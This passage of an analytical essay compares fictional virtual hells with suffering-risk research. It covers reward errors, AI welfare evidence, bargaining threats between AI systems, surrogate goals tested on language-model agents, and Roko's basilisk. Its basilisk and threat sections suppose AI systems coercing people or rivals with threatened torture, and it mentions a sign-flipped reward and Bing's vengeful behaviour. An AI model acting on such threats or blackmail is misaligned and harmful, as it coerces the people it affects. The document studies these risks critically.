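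One reason for doubt is that detailed simulation is wasteful. Meteorologists predict storms without modelling every molecule of air, and a very capable system should be able to predict a person's vote without simulating most of their brain. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model use the transcripts to answer surveys as those people would. On a standard social survey, the model matched participants' answers about 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later, without simulating anyone's brain. But predicting how someone would behave after years of isolation may need much more detail than predicting their politics.

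Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2008 that programmers look for a "nonperson predicate", a test that never approves a program that is a person. The test could wrongly reject harmless programs, so its users would have to forgo some simulations they could safely have run. Nobody knows how to write such a test that approves anything much more sophisticated than a pocket calculator.

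### Does a negative signal have to hurt?

Suffering might also come from the way a system learns. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) that pain may be widespread among animals because it is useful. If so, an advanced system that created many smaller learning programs might give them something like pain for the same reason.

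The surgeon Paul Brand's work offers some evidence that pain is hard to replace. He treated people who kept injuring their hands because leprosy had left them without feeling there. His team built gloves with pressure sensors that sounded a warning, but patients ignored it when they wanted to finish a job. The team then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that could still feel, but patients switched the device off. For them, a useful signal apparently had to be unpleasant and impossible to turn off. A programmer has an easier task because he can make a signal change a program's behaviour directly.

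In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a program tries different actions and an algorithm adjusts it to earn higher numbers, called rewards. A minus sign can't be what makes a reward painful. Suppose a robot gets −10 whenever it hits a wall and 0 otherwise. If its programmer adds 10 to every reward, the robot gets 0 for a collision and 10 otherwise, so it never receives a negative number. The best behaviour is still the same, as long as every training run has the same length.

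Something negative does remain, however. Many algorithms learn from the difference between the reward and a prediction of it:

error = reward received − reward predicted

If the robot predicted a clear path and hit a wall, the error is −10 − 0 = −10 on the original scale and 0 − 10 = −10 on the new one. A program that learns this way will have negative errors whenever things go worse than predicted, whatever scale its programmer uses.

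The main objection to the argument is that none of these numbers need be felt. Human brains constantly correct errors without distress, for instance when a hand adjusts its path towards a cup. Cliff was right that a hand starts to move away from a flame before the pain arrives, but he was wrong to assume that weeks of starvation were like that reflex.

The objection is even stronger for the usual training of language models. The model normally doesn't see its reward. After it produces an answer, a separate procedure uses the reward to adjust the model's internal settings, so it is unclear what would feel the punishment. But a model trained to avoid failure might develop a lasting internal state that works somewhat like anxiety and becomes active in later tasks. The objection doesn't rule out that such a state could be felt.

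### Recent research on AI suffering

Researchers disagree about whether any AI system could feel such a state. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues recommend looking for features that are important in scientific theories of consciousness, such as a mechanism that makes information available throughout the system. Finding more of these features should make us more confident that a system is conscious, but wouldn't prove it. Even a conscious system might not suffer, because its experiences could all be neutral.

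The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case better software wouldn't produce it.

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who studies sentience, warns in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that users may mistake a chatbot's learned imitation of a humanlike companion for a real one. He also warns that AI systems might have a form of consciousness so unlike ours that nobody would recognise it from their conversation. In both cases, what a model says about its feelings is poor evidence of whether it is conscious.

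Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a report on the model's testing, describes a possible case of distress during training. The model worked out that the answer to a mathematics problem was 24, but training had mistakenly rewarded 48. It kept writing 48, noticing the mistake and trying again in increasingly agitated language, a pattern the company called "answer thrashing". Anthropic's researchers also found internal activity that they associated with panic and frustration. This activity is better evidence of distress than the words alone, but it doesn't show that the model felt panic, because a model needs some internal representation of panic just to write about a panicking character.

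If the model did suffer, nobody intended it, and the remedy was to correct an answer key. Anthropic had a practical reason to make that correction anyway, because the model was learning bad mathematics from the same error. Crace's famines are a harder case because they served their purpose, so there was no similar practical reason to remove them.

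## Could threats between rivals lead to virtual hells?

Someone may threaten to build a hell and put people in it only to get something from somebody else who cares about them. In "USS Callister", Daly controls Walton's copy by threatening to hurt copies of Walton's young son, and the Pavulean politicians use Chay to put similar pressure on Prin.

Governments or AI systems could use the same method on each other. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, classes it as an agential s-risk, one in which someone causes suffering on purpose. He writes that one side in an escalating conflict might threaten to bring about the worst outcomes it can to force the other to yield.

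When a state uses hell to deter its own subjects, they can try to avoid it by behaving, but the victims of a threat between rivals can't save themselves, because the decision belongs to a government that may be light years away. The threat works only on a rival who cares about the victims. If the rival gives in, nobody has to build the hell.

### Why a threat needs commitment

In a simple example, two civilisations want the same moon, which is worth 10 to each. The one that holds it is compassionate. The other threatens to torment a million simulated people unless it is given the moon. The threatener would lose 1 by running the simulation, and the target would mind the torment as much as losing 100.

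Suppose the target refuses. The threatener can do nothing and get 0, or run the simulation and get −1. Tormenting people can no longer win him the moon, so a threatener who cares only about his own payoff will do nothing. A target who foresees this has no reason to hand over the moon.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, including threats of this kind. In the forum version, which carries the Effective Altruism Foundation's name, Clifton explains that rational agents who meet only once would never carry out such a threat, because it isn't credible. But he also describes several ways to make it credible.

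A threatener who expects to make more demands may accept a loss of 1 now to gain a reputation worth more than 1 later. People also carry out threats at a loss when they have nothing to gain later. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. People typically reject unfair offers, even though it costs them money.

The other way is to commit in advance, by removing the option of backing down or attaching a penalty to it. The threatener could give control of the simulation to a program that starts it unless the target gives up the moon by a deadline, and let the target inspect the code. Clifton thinks AI systems might find it easier than people do to make such commitments, because they may be able to read each other's code or modify themselves. But they lack the signs of anger that humans evolved, which help show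 that a person means what they say.

If the target refuses and the threatener runs the virtual hell, the suffering may serve nobody's purpose. The threatener wanted the target to believe the threat and would have preferred never to carry it out. A threatener with no reputation to protect would gladly stop the simulation if nobody would find out.

The two stories avoid the credibility problem in different ways. Unlike an ordinary kidnapper, Daly can kill his hostage and keep bargaining, because he can make another copy of the boy. The Pavulean politicians don't need to commit themselves to anything, because Chay will go on suffering if they do nothing. This makes an existing hell a convenient source of hostages, even if its operators built it for another reason.

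### When does threatening pay?

If the threatener is fully committed and the chance of refusal is *q*, its average payoff from making the threat is

10(1 − *q*) − 1*q* = 10 − 11*q*

This is positive whenever *q* is below 10/11, or about 91%. The threat can therefore be worth making even if the target will probably refuse. If the chance of refusal is 50%, the threatener gains 4.5 on average, while the target loses 55 on average because it is equally likely to give up a moon worth 10 or suffer a harm of 100.

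The threatener's break-even point depends on what it would cost to carry out the threat.

| Cost of carrying out the threat | Threatening pays if the chance of refusal is below |
|---:|---:|
| 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% |

Cheap simulation makes the most difference when it replaces an expensive way of hurting the target. If the only alternative is a war that would cost the threatener 90, the threatener should make the threat only when it is almost sure of getting the moon. Reducing the cost from 1 to 0.01 barely widens the range of situations in which the threat is worth making, but it would let the threatener torment a hundred times as many people for the same money.

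A target that is certain the threatener will follow through does better to give in, losing 10 instead of 100. It should refuse if it thinks the chance of that is below 10%. It may also refuse in order to discourage future threats, or because it has already committed itself to refusing. The suffering happens when the target refuses and the threatener really is committed to carrying out the threat.

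If a target could convince everyone that it would always refuse, anyone who threatened it would lose by doing so, and sensible rivals would stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a more flexible policy, which LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* quotes. If someone in the ultimatum game demanded $6 when Yudkowsky thought $5 was fair, he would accept with a probability slightly below five in six, so that the demand earned slightly less on average than a fair one. Our threatener has no fair claim to the moon, so the target would have to refuse more than ten times in 11 to make the threat unprofitable. If the threatener lost only 0.01 by carrying out the threat, the target would have to refuse more than 999 times in 1,000. The target would also suffer terribly whenever a threatener had committed itself without knowing about the policy.

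### Why rivals fail to make a deal

Rivals may fail to reach a deal even though running the simulation leaves both worse off than a deal would. Clifton takes two explanations from research on war. The rivals may not trust each other to keep an agreement, or each may know something about its own strength that the other doesn't and have a reason to exaggerate that strength.

Suppose two countries are disputing a territory worth 100, and a strong army would have a 70% chance of winning it. If fighting costs each side 10, a country with a strong army expects to gain 60 from war. Either country can claim to have a strong army, so a settlement that both would accept whether or not the claims are true would have to give each of them 60, a total of 120. If fighting costs each side 25, each needs only 45, so they can make peace. Clifton cites a more general result by the political scientists Mark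 Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who showed in a model of this kind that a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough.

Baliga and Sjöström (2024) are also pessimistic in *Causes of War*. They argue that even rivals who can write and enforce any contract may do best to bargain in a way that risks war. If the rivals have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

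Rivals can also commit to incompatible demands. In an example from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands before discovering that they add up to 120%. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even arbitrarily capable agents might make incompatible demands because they start from different assumptions about each other.

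### Something harmless to threaten

If a target can't always prevent threats, it might be able to redirect them to something unimportant. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, hoping that Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses his demands and he makes it, he has wasted some platinum and she is still alive.

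This is a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Few people could make themselves dread a platinum sphere, but the civilisation with the moon could appoint an AI representative that did. The representative would have to give in to threats exactly as often as the civilisation did before. If it refused half the time, and making the sphere took as many resources as running the simulation, the threatener would still gain 4.5 on average. The target's average loss would fall from 55 to 5, because it would lose the moon half the time and nothing otherwise. The threatener therefore has little reason to object. A policy of always refusing would deprive the threatener of its gains and might provoke it to punish the target for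 adopting the policy.

Alice has to convince Bob that she really cares about spheres, but once she does, she has a reason to keep it secret. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. He also suggests that a future threatener might check its target's values by running a faithful simulation of the target, though that simulation might be able to suffer.

Threatening to make the sphere also has to appeal to Bob about as much as threatening Alice's life. If platinum becomes too expensive, he will go back to threatening to kill her, and if it becomes too cheap, he may threaten her more often. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that neither side will usually know exactly how attractive the two threats are. Bob might also make both threats at once to increase the pressure. Baumann would discourage this by making Alice mind bigger spheres more, so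 that Bob can make a stronger threat without threatening her life.

Yudkowsky, who independently proposed something similar, objects that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to change its values again. Alice now really dreads the sphere, so she has the same reason to protect herself from threats about it, perhaps by adopting another surrogate goal. Clifton worries that each new goal would have to be slightly more tempting to threaten than the last, so a long series of them could leave the target much worse off. Baumann replies that Alice could commit herself to keeping her new values, and he doesn't think the problem is insurmountable.

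A surrogate goal only helps against a rival who uses suffering as a means to an end. It would be useless against a sadist, who wants the victims to suffer and doesn't care about platinum.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language-model agents can behave as if they had a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios involving threats. In a typical one, a competitor says it will spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the business leaves the local market. The surrogate threat is to burn $100 instead, and the agent is supposed to respond to both threats the same way.

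Simply telling a model to do this worked much less well than two other methods. One was to train the model on examples, for which the researchers used GPT-3.5, an old model by then. The other split the job into three separate steps. A model checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version alone. The last step left out the original because a model may give in less often when its input shows that nobody will get hurt. Both methods were about equally good at making responses to surrogate threats match responses to ordinary ones, but the three-step method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. These experiments tested only the target's side, so they don't show that a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to threaten it.

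### Agreements that are safe whatever happens

Surrogate goals are a special case of what *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) calls a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved, so they don't have to agree on what would have happened without it.

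*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which each of two players wants to dare while the other swerves. If each player expects the other to swerve, each expects a payoff of 5, so both will reject an agreement to decide by coin toss who swerves, which would give each an average of only 3. But both should accept the agreement in the last column.

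| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Under the agreement, the players write down their choices, reveal them simultaneously and then do whatever the agreement prescribes for that combination. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before and presumably make the same choices. The gains come partly from an extra move available to the second player. It gives the first player 8 and the second player 0, so the second player would never choose it on his own, but the agreement requires the first player to share the 8 with him.

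If both players write "dare", the agreement has them draw lots between a crash and both swerving, with a 5/12 chance of a crash so that each averages −2. If a crash means that someone runs a virtual hell, the agreement would prevent it more than half the time when neither side backs down. But the agreement is safe only for the players, because the simulated people count only as much as one of the players cares about them.

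Rivals could go further and agree to renegotiate if their demands prove incompatible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes computer programs that bargain as they normally would, but replace a wasteful outcome with one better for both sides. DiGiovanni explains that, under certain assumptions, each party would choose to take part and would end up no worse off than if it had conceded everything. In the moon example, the target would lose at most 10 instead of 100. Rivals could also accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Both sides in *Surface Detail* promise to do this, but the losing side cheats.

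DiGiovanni gives several reasons such agreements might fail. A party that no longer fears conflict may make higher demands, much as people may take more risks once they have insurance. The parties may prefer different agreements and argue over which to adopt. One party may already have made a crude commitment that rules out any agreement. DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but that the stakes are high enough to justify making this more likely.

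### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, imagined a benevolent, superintelligent AI that would want people to build it as soon as possible, because it could prevent so much harm. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had heard the argument would be in particular danger, so readers named it after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko presented the threat as a reason not to build such an AI.

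The argument has the same structure as the threat over the moon. The AI demands money and effort, and torments those who refuse. If those people have died by then, it would presumably have to recreate them as uploaded minds. People who didn't regard those copies as themselves would have less to fear.

Most commentators reject the argument because the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat. By the time it could punish anyone, people would already have donated or not, and torturing them would only waste resources. Roko's readers also have to imagine both the demand and the commitment, whereas the moon's owner receives a demand from a rival who can show that it has committed itself.

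The best reply relies on a decision theory that Yudkowsky proposed. Two copies of the same program can expect to make the same choice, so each has a reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither can influence the other. Similarly, if someone today could predict the AI's decisions accurately, her choice would depend on what the AI was going to do. An AI that reasoned this way might punish people who didn't help, because being the kind of AI that punishes would have made them help.

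The basilisk threat works only if somebody builds this AI, it reasons in this way, and people today can predict it well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff and are willing to give in. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed like this even if they tried. The AI would prefer people to believe in the punishment without having to carry it out, just as the Pavulean authorities could have saved money with an empty Hell. An agent who can reason about such threats can also adopt a policy of ignoring them. According to LessWrong, nobody has proved that agents using these decision theories would give in to blackmail, but nobody has fully worked out how to make an agent immune to it.

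Another difficulty is that one can imagine many other AIs that would reward or punish different behavior. One LessWrong reader asked about an AI that rewards those who help create it and leaves everyone else alone. It is just as easy to imagine one that punishes people for helping. Critics of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case he exists, have long objected that a different god might punish believers.

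Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made the argument famous. Outsiders often took the ban as proof that the forum's members believed it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* says that they generally didn't. This is the community's account of itself, and the ban made independent evidence hard to collect, but critics have offered little evidence apart from the ban. Yudkowsky later explained that he never thought Roko was right and had deleted the post in case some variant of the idea was dangerous. Roko did report that one person had terrible nightmares about the idea.

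Another LessWrong reader observed that the main objection depends on the gap in time. An AI that already existed and had living opponents might want to make its threats credible. Punishing one opponent could affect how the others behaved, which would give this AI the motive that Roko's AI lacks.

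## How do fiction's motives compare with those in suffering-risk research?

Researchers who study suffering risks have also listed reasons someone might fill a computer with suffering minds. Their list includes most of the motives found in the stories but groups them differently. Some researchers worry more about people who would tolerate a virtual hell than about people who would want one.

### Baumann's three categories

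Baumann's classification of s-risks, published in 2018 and updated in 2022, sorts them by how the suffering would come about. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal also causes a lot of suffering. Whoever is responsible either doesn't care or would prefer a painless alternative but won't make the sacrifices it requires.

He gives three examples of such goals. The first is cheap production, as in factory farming, where the cheapest methods make animals miserable. The second is information. Scientists might experiment on minds that can suffer, or an AI system might simulate such minds to predict what people will do. The third is entertainment. People have long enjoyed watching gladiators and public executions, and violent films and games harm nobody only because their victims are fictional.

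Agential s-risks arise when someone actively wants to cause harm. Baumann attributes them to sadism, hatred of another group, a wish to punish real or imagined wrongdoing, and escalating conflicts, including threats rivals may make. These causes can reinforce each other, since war tends to make people crueller and more vengeful. Malevolent leaders would make agential s-risks worse.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals go hungry, fall ill and get eaten, and this would be an s-risk if it were common on many planets. If human settlers took wildlife to other planets, Baumann would call the resulting suffering incidental. He finds natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds because nobody has seen any sign of alien life and he sees little reason to expect a huge new source of natural suffering.

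He also suggests sorting s-risks by who would suffer, whether anyone could prevent them, and whether anyone has thought of them yet. He thinks his examples together might account for only a small part of the total risk, since there may be s-risks we can't foresee, just as medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb.

### Later versions and risk factors

DiGiovanni's beginner's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) keeps the three categories but adds some causes. One is a future form of slavery, in which rulers force enormous numbers of digital minds to do the computing for a civilisation spread across galaxies. The likelihood of this s-risk depends partly on how hard it is to design workers who don't suffer. He thinks it is unlikely if designing them is easy, but some rulers won't make the effort if it is hard.

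He also describes a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI system good values. Suppose they want it to minimise suffering, *S*, so they tell it to maximise −*S*. If somebody gets the sign wrong, it will maximise *S*. The same mistake in a system built to make paperclips would only lead to fewer paperclips, because suffering isn't part of its goal. OpenAI once made a harmless mistake of this kind, when a bug caused a language model to favour outputs that people rated poorly. A near miss could produce a machine that pursues suffering as much as AM does, even though its designers wanted to minimise it.

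Baumann has also listed conditions that make s-risks more likely or more severe. An early version of the list, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, has four: advanced technology, too little concern about suffering, political polarisation, and inadequate security. He guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that works well in other ways can partly make up for a single weakness. For example, if few people cared about suffering but the government gave every group's values a fair hearing, those few might still achieve a lot.

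In *Surface Detail*, many civilisations care about the inmates of the virtual hells, but the galaxy is bitterly split over whether to allow the hells, and nobody can enforce a ban. The civilisations' concern achieves little until some of them break the rules.

Buhler's later, simpler scheme separates how much power agents have to cause suffering from how much of that power belongs to those especially likely to use it that way. Making simulations easier to run would increase the first, and a sadist's rise to power would increase the second.

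### The motives side by side

The table applies the prison warden test to one story for each motive. The research categories are Baumann's, or the nearest fit where he doesn't mention the motive.

| Motive | Story | End, means or side effect? | Research category | What would remove the motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious enforcement | *Surface Detail* | Means for politicians who want obedience; end for believers who think sinners must burn | Agential (nearest cause: retribution) | For the politicians, obedience without a hell; for the believers, a change of doctrine |
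| Criminal punishment | "White Christmas" (Joe's copy) | End, if the officer thinks it deserved | Agential (retribution) | Accepting that the copy is innocent or has suffered enough |
| Interrogation | *Altered Carbon* | Means | Unclear | The answer, or a way to read it from the captive's memory |
| Revenge | "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | End | Agential (hatred, sadism) | Perhaps nothing; possibly a life of its own for AM |
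| Entertainment | "Black Museum" | Means for the owner; end for sadistic visitors | Incidental for the business; agential for the sadists | For the owner, convincing puppets; for the sadists, learning that the victim feels nothing |
| Labour or research | "Lena"; *Crystal Nights* | Mostly a side effect of overwork; means in the famines | Incidental | Equally cheap software that can't suffer; another way to evolve intelligence |
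| Threats | "USS Callister" (Walton's son) | Means | Agential (conflict) | A target who is known never to give in |

The last column is about motives, and removing one doesn't necessarily free anybody, as the copies in Rolo's keychains show.

### Where the categories don't match

Interrogation is hard to classify because Baumann distinguishes incidental suffering, which nobody wants for itself, from agential suffering, which someone intends. Kovacs's captors in the novel intend to hurt him, but as far as we know only to get an answer. Baumann classes threats as agential and harmful experiments as incidental, although both can involve suffering as a means to an end.

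DiGiovanni calls an s-risk agential if an intelligent being causes it intentionally, and says that an AI system might create suffering either for its own sake or as a means to something else. He classes the suffering of slaves as mostly incidental, but makes an exception for corporal punishment. By that standard, MMAcevedo's overwork is incidental, while the misery of Greta's copy during its months in the white room is agential, because Matt needs that misery to make the copy obey.

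This seems a sensible distinction, because the two cases need different remedies. An employer could give MMAcevedo a shorter day and lose only some output. Matt's company couldn't make the white room comfortable, because a comfortable copy would have no reason to work. The company would have to persuade it another way or stop using copies.

If the company edited the copy until it loved making toast, nobody would suffer, so the result would be neither a virtual hell nor an s-risk. But Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in *Digital Minds*, think that somebody whose memory and personality were repeatedly altered to suit their captors might be the victim of a very serious wrong. Removing the copy's pain would therefore not settle whether anyone should have made it.

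Baumann classes suffering caused for entertainment as incidental. He is describing people who enjoy violent spectacles, many of whom would enjoy a fake just as much. The last visitors to the Black Museum, however, want Clayton to be in pain. Baumann would presumably class these visitors, Rolo's most loyal customers, as sadists, so the stories may not contradict him.

Baumann doesn't list religion as a separate cause, and mentions it only as a reason people may hate those of the wrong faith. The Pavulean Hell therefore falls partly under retribution and partly under control. DiGiovanni comes closer to the politicians' motive when he says dictators might impose disproportionate punishments to display their power. But displaying power would be an odd reason for the Pavuleans to have a Hell, since they deny that it exists.

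A virtual hell can't arise naturally, because somebody has to build the computer. The closest case to natural suffering in these stories is *Crystal Nights*, where creatures called Phites evolve in a simulation much as animals did on Earth. DiGiovanni mentions detailed simulations of evolution as a possible source of incidental s-risks, since the people running them might leave the suffering in to keep the results accurate or to save effort. The Phites are worse off, because Cliff and Crace add famines of their own.

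### A few victims or trillions

Baumann doesn't count even factory farming as an s-risk, because he requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than there is now. According to DiGiovanni, people killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020. Joe's copy and AM's five captives are far too few to meet Baumann's standard.

Counting victims can be misleading when minds run fast, though. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, describes the copy of Greta as enduring many months in a few seconds, which is more than a million times normal speed. At a million times normal speed, 8,200 copies would together experience as much time as all 8.2 billion people alive today. If 8.2 million households each kept one copy in a white room, the copies would experience a thousand times as much.

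By the same measure, the 152 billion years lived by MMAcevedo's copies equal less than 19 years of the present human population's experience. The copies are all of one man's mind, and it isn't clear how many of those years are miserable. These figures also leave out animals, which greatly outnumber people. Still, the figures show that a service sold to ordinary homes could cause suffering on an enormous scale without an emperor or a war. Writers mostly follow a few people because readers find it hard to care about 8.2 million households at once. "Lena" avoids this problem by making all its victims copies of the same man.

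### What researchers took from the stories

In 2017, Max Daniel introduced s-risks to an audience of effective altruists in Boston by telling them about Greta and Matt. He worked for the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. Both his notes and the transcript, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, begin with the story. He doesn't name the episode, but the details match "White Christmas".

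Daniel then told his audience that this would almost certainly never happen, because no future people imagine now is likely to happen exactly as imagined. He also said the story wasn't an s-risk. He used it to argue that artificial minds might be able to suffer, and that someone without evil intent, like Matt, could cause severe suffering.

Daniel thought evil intent accounted for only a tiny part of the problem. He was more worried about accidents and conflict. People might create a "voiceless" generation of digital minds that couldn't use written language, and not notice their suffering. An AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips might run simulations of conscious beings to learn about manufacturing. Agents competing for resources might also hurt each other even though they all disliked suffering. He treated Matt's coercion as a small example of such a conflict, so the white room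 could also be classified that way.

The talk has reached people well beyond that audience. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, lists it first among its introductions to s-risks, so many newcomers probably meet the subject through *Black Mirror*.

Around 2025, Carrigan's *The millions of instances of (accidental) torture* discussed the danger that early attempts at uploading would torture huge numbers of minds before somebody switched them off. He compared this with Banks's digital hells, which he said still haunted him fifteen years after he read the book. The comparison shows how bad the result could be but not how it would happen, because Banks's operators torture people deliberately and Carrigan's programmers would do it by mistake. Althaus and colleagues' footnote on the novel is more directly relevant because it is about the builders' motives. On an internet forum, a reader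 responding to another classification of s-risks cited Ellison's story to distinguish pure pain from the added anguish of understanding that things will probably get worse forever.

Fiction has most clearly influenced how researchers explain s-risks to beginners, but none of this shows that it gave them the idea. In 2011, a year after *Surface Detail* came out, Brian Tomasik, whose writing influenced the field, published a post on dystopian futures that included simulations full of suffering. That timing doesn't prove that he got the idea from Banks, and Daniel's own argument also draws on Bostrom's work on AI and existential risk.

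Mogensen and colleagues raise similar worries without retelling a story, though they admit that digital minds have "an air of science fiction". They reason that software is easy to copy, so a few conscious systems could soon become a vast population. If people treated these minds like characters in a computer game, they might deceive, coerce and delete them on a large scale. An important part of the minds' welfare might also depend on what happened during training, when no customer would be talking to them.

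### Are stories evidence?

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a tendency psychologists call availability bias. Daniel points out that nobody can remember a catastrophe that has never happened, so people may dismiss s-risks too quickly. A story gives them something to picture. But Baumann worries that one memorable scenario will seem more typical than it is, so he sketches many scenarios briefly instead of describing one in detail.

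Fiction can draw attention to the risk of digital suffering and still mislead people about its likely causes. Someone who has never thought about digital minds may underestimate the risk, then watch "White Christmas" and attribute too much of it to digital minds being forced to run kitchen appliances. A second story with a different cause might help. Anyone who also knows "Lena" will at least have considered a virtual hell where nobody has to threaten the worker.

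In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to starting from stories at all. He criticizes people who respond to any discussion of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He says they treat the films like historical cases from another planet, even though they don't believe them. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake when somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware before remembering that the character was fictional.

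One of his arguments is that storytellers need to entertain. He quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity dies out without warning, even though this may be much more likely than a heroic victory over robots. Similarly, a vengeful captain gives an actor more to do than a hell that exists because nobody checked a setting. Fiction may have many malicious builders more because they make good villains than because such people are likely to build a hell.

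His other main argument is that an author has to choose one course of events and can't say "I don't know". Every added detail makes the story less likely to come true. Suppose a plot needs ten independent things to happen, each with a 50% chance. The chance of all ten is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%

If the general danger requires only three of them, and the rest are about Matt, Greta and the toast, its chance is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The figures are invented, but with odds like these, Daniel can be almost certain that the story won't happen and still take its subject seriously. Removing the details one at a time and seeing whether the worry remains may also be a safe way to use fiction.

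Yudkowsky would probably still object, because starting with a story determines in advance which worry we examine. Somebody who begins with *The Matrix* will ask who would win a war between people and machines, and may never ask whether there would be a war. He thinks the worst effect of borrowing other people's imagination is that it stops us from using our own. This is a good reason not to take a list of risks from fiction, but a weaker objection to using a story to illustrate an idea reached some other way.

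Some philosophical arguments only need an outcome to be possible. *Black Mirror as Philosophizing About Immortality, Technology and Human Nature* (2022) draws on "White Christmas", "Black Museum" and "USS Callister" to argue against seeking immortality through uploading. It uses the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so the argument can rely on stories that don't provide them.

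But the same stories cause a problem for this argument. The police copy Joe without his permission, and Daly makes copies from stolen DNA. In a world like that, someone who refuses to upload may still end up with a copy in hell. If she counts that copy as herself, her worst outcome is equally bad whichever option she chooses, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. She would have to compare how likely that outcome is under each option, and the episodes don't include enough information to do that.

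Daniel says his argument about s-risks isn't Pascal's wager, because it doesn't ask anyone to act on a tiny chance of something terrible. He relies on current scientific theories and general knowledge of the world, and on that basis he thinks s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. That claim about likelihood needs evidence that Greta and Matt can't provide.

Surveys can provide a little evidence of how people might treat AI systems that could feel. Mogensen and colleagues cite one in which only about a third of American adults accepted, or leaned towards, legal personhood for such systems. In another, 71% thought people should treat them with respect, and 57% supported developing welfare standards for them. These answers are more encouraging than "Lena", but people who sincerely favour kindness may still buy cheaper products that depend on suffering. Mogensen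 and colleagues and one of the story's readers both draw a comparison with factory farming.

Buhler's worry that campaigns against sadism could spread it applies to any discussion of the subject. If sadists are as unlikely to cause an s-risk as he thinks, even a small increase in the number of people who find the idea attractive might outweigh the benefit of warning everyone else. He doesn't claim to know that this happens, and suggests studying whether sadism has historically become more common as people heard more about it. Experiments and surveys might also help.

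If he is right, fiction is a bigger problem than research, because far more people watch *Black Mirror* than read papers about s-risks. By the same reasoning, one more paper would add little to what the public already knows. But a paper could still do harm if it explained how to build a hell or reached an unusually powerful sadist. Keeping quiet is also risky. Yudkowsky banned discussion of Roko's basilisk, and the ban made it famous.

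Stories might also influence AI systems. DiGiovanni warns that systems trained on human writing could imitate human vengefulness, and gives the early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example. Human writing includes stories about vengeful computers, so AM's speech about hate might influence a model. But the model would also learn from the much larger number of texts in which people condemn torture, and a model that can write a convincing villain doesn't necessarily act like one.
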